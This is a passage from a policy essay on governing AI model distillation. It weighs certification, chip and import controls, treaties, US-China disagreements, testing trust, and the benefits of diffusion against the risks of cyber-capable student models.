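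A country could lose its certificate for failing to test models before release, without anyone having to prove that a particular model was distilled. Its exporters would then have a reason to press the government to improve. But import controls are a poor way to stop the distilled model from spreading. Customs officers can't tell which model helped to write a piece of software, and a company abroad can download the weights without importing any goods. Restrictions on chips would hinder a developer that needs 2,000 of them for pretraining, but would barely affect one that needs 16 to adapt an existing model.

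Proposed treaties to prevent superintelligence would ban dangerous AI research as well as limit training. Such a ban could in principle cover a distillation project that uses very few chips. Inspectors would have to find the project through informants or intelligence, because it would use too little computing power to be detected by that alone. The ban would still bind only the countries that had signed the treaty.

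### The dispute between the United States and China

A regime that excluded the United States or China would miss many of the strongest teacher or student models. The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong. American agencies call Chinese distillation campaigns malicious. China's Ministry of Commerce defends the practice, and in September it accused the United States of seeking "a monopoly over computing power", as Chen and Li reported.

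Under a treaty that banned unauthorised distillation, China would have to help enforce American companies' terms of service against its own developers, so it would have little reason to sign. Capability tests and release controls avoid this dispute because they apply equally to distilled models and to models trained without a teacher. A lower compute threshold would also apply equally to both, though China might see intrusive inspection of its data centres as another attempt to limit its computing power.

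The two countries are closer on regulating powerful models in general. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2024 draft law in which influential Chinese scholars proposed special rules for models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. The use threshold could help cover distilled models, because a small student model may become popular enough to meet it. The draft shows that such rules have support in China, although it was not government policy.

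A narrower agreement on account fraud might also be possible. Each country would punish people who use false identities to extract a closed model's outputs, whichever country the model came from, and would leave permitted distillation alone. This would partly answer China's complaint about double standards. American officials would have to accept the same rule for American companies, though some officials see AI mainly as a contest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

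Testing would require a lot of trust even without a dispute over distillation. Chen and Li, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. If an American company won't give an ally's testers early access, Chinese inspectors seem very unlikely to get it. Each country could instead test its own models using methods both had agreed on, but neither could be sure the other was reporting its results honestly.

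### The case for diffusion

Some people would consider a regime that stopped distillation harmful. Distillation turns expensive abilities into models that a school, clinic or small company can afford, and an open-weight student model lets them keep private data on their own computers. Distillation also weakens the position of the few companies that can pay for frontier training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits, also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated.

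Businesses already rely on this competition. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. On the routing service OpenRouter, Chinese models were also used more than American ones each week for 19 consecutive weeks up to early September 2026. These figures show heavy demand for Chinese models, but not that most users prefer them, because OpenRouter is only one service and probably attracts customers who care about price. At least some of these Chinese models probably gained part of their ability through distillation from American models.

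The argument is strongest for ordinary skills such as translation, teaching and routine programming. It's much weaker for a student model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Defenders can use such a model too, but a hospital may need months to install a patch that an attacker can work around in hours. A government that changes its mind about a closed model can order the provider to withdraw it, but it can't undo an open release.

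This favours controls based on particular dangerous abilities over controls on distillation itself. A regime could exempt most students from licensing and let licensed developers publish small versions of their own models after testing. It could also require a waiting period before anyone in a member state released a student with serious cyber abilities. During that period, software makers could use the licensed teacher to find and fix flaws in their products. The developer in the test case could still ignore the waiting period, so software makers would not always get the full time.
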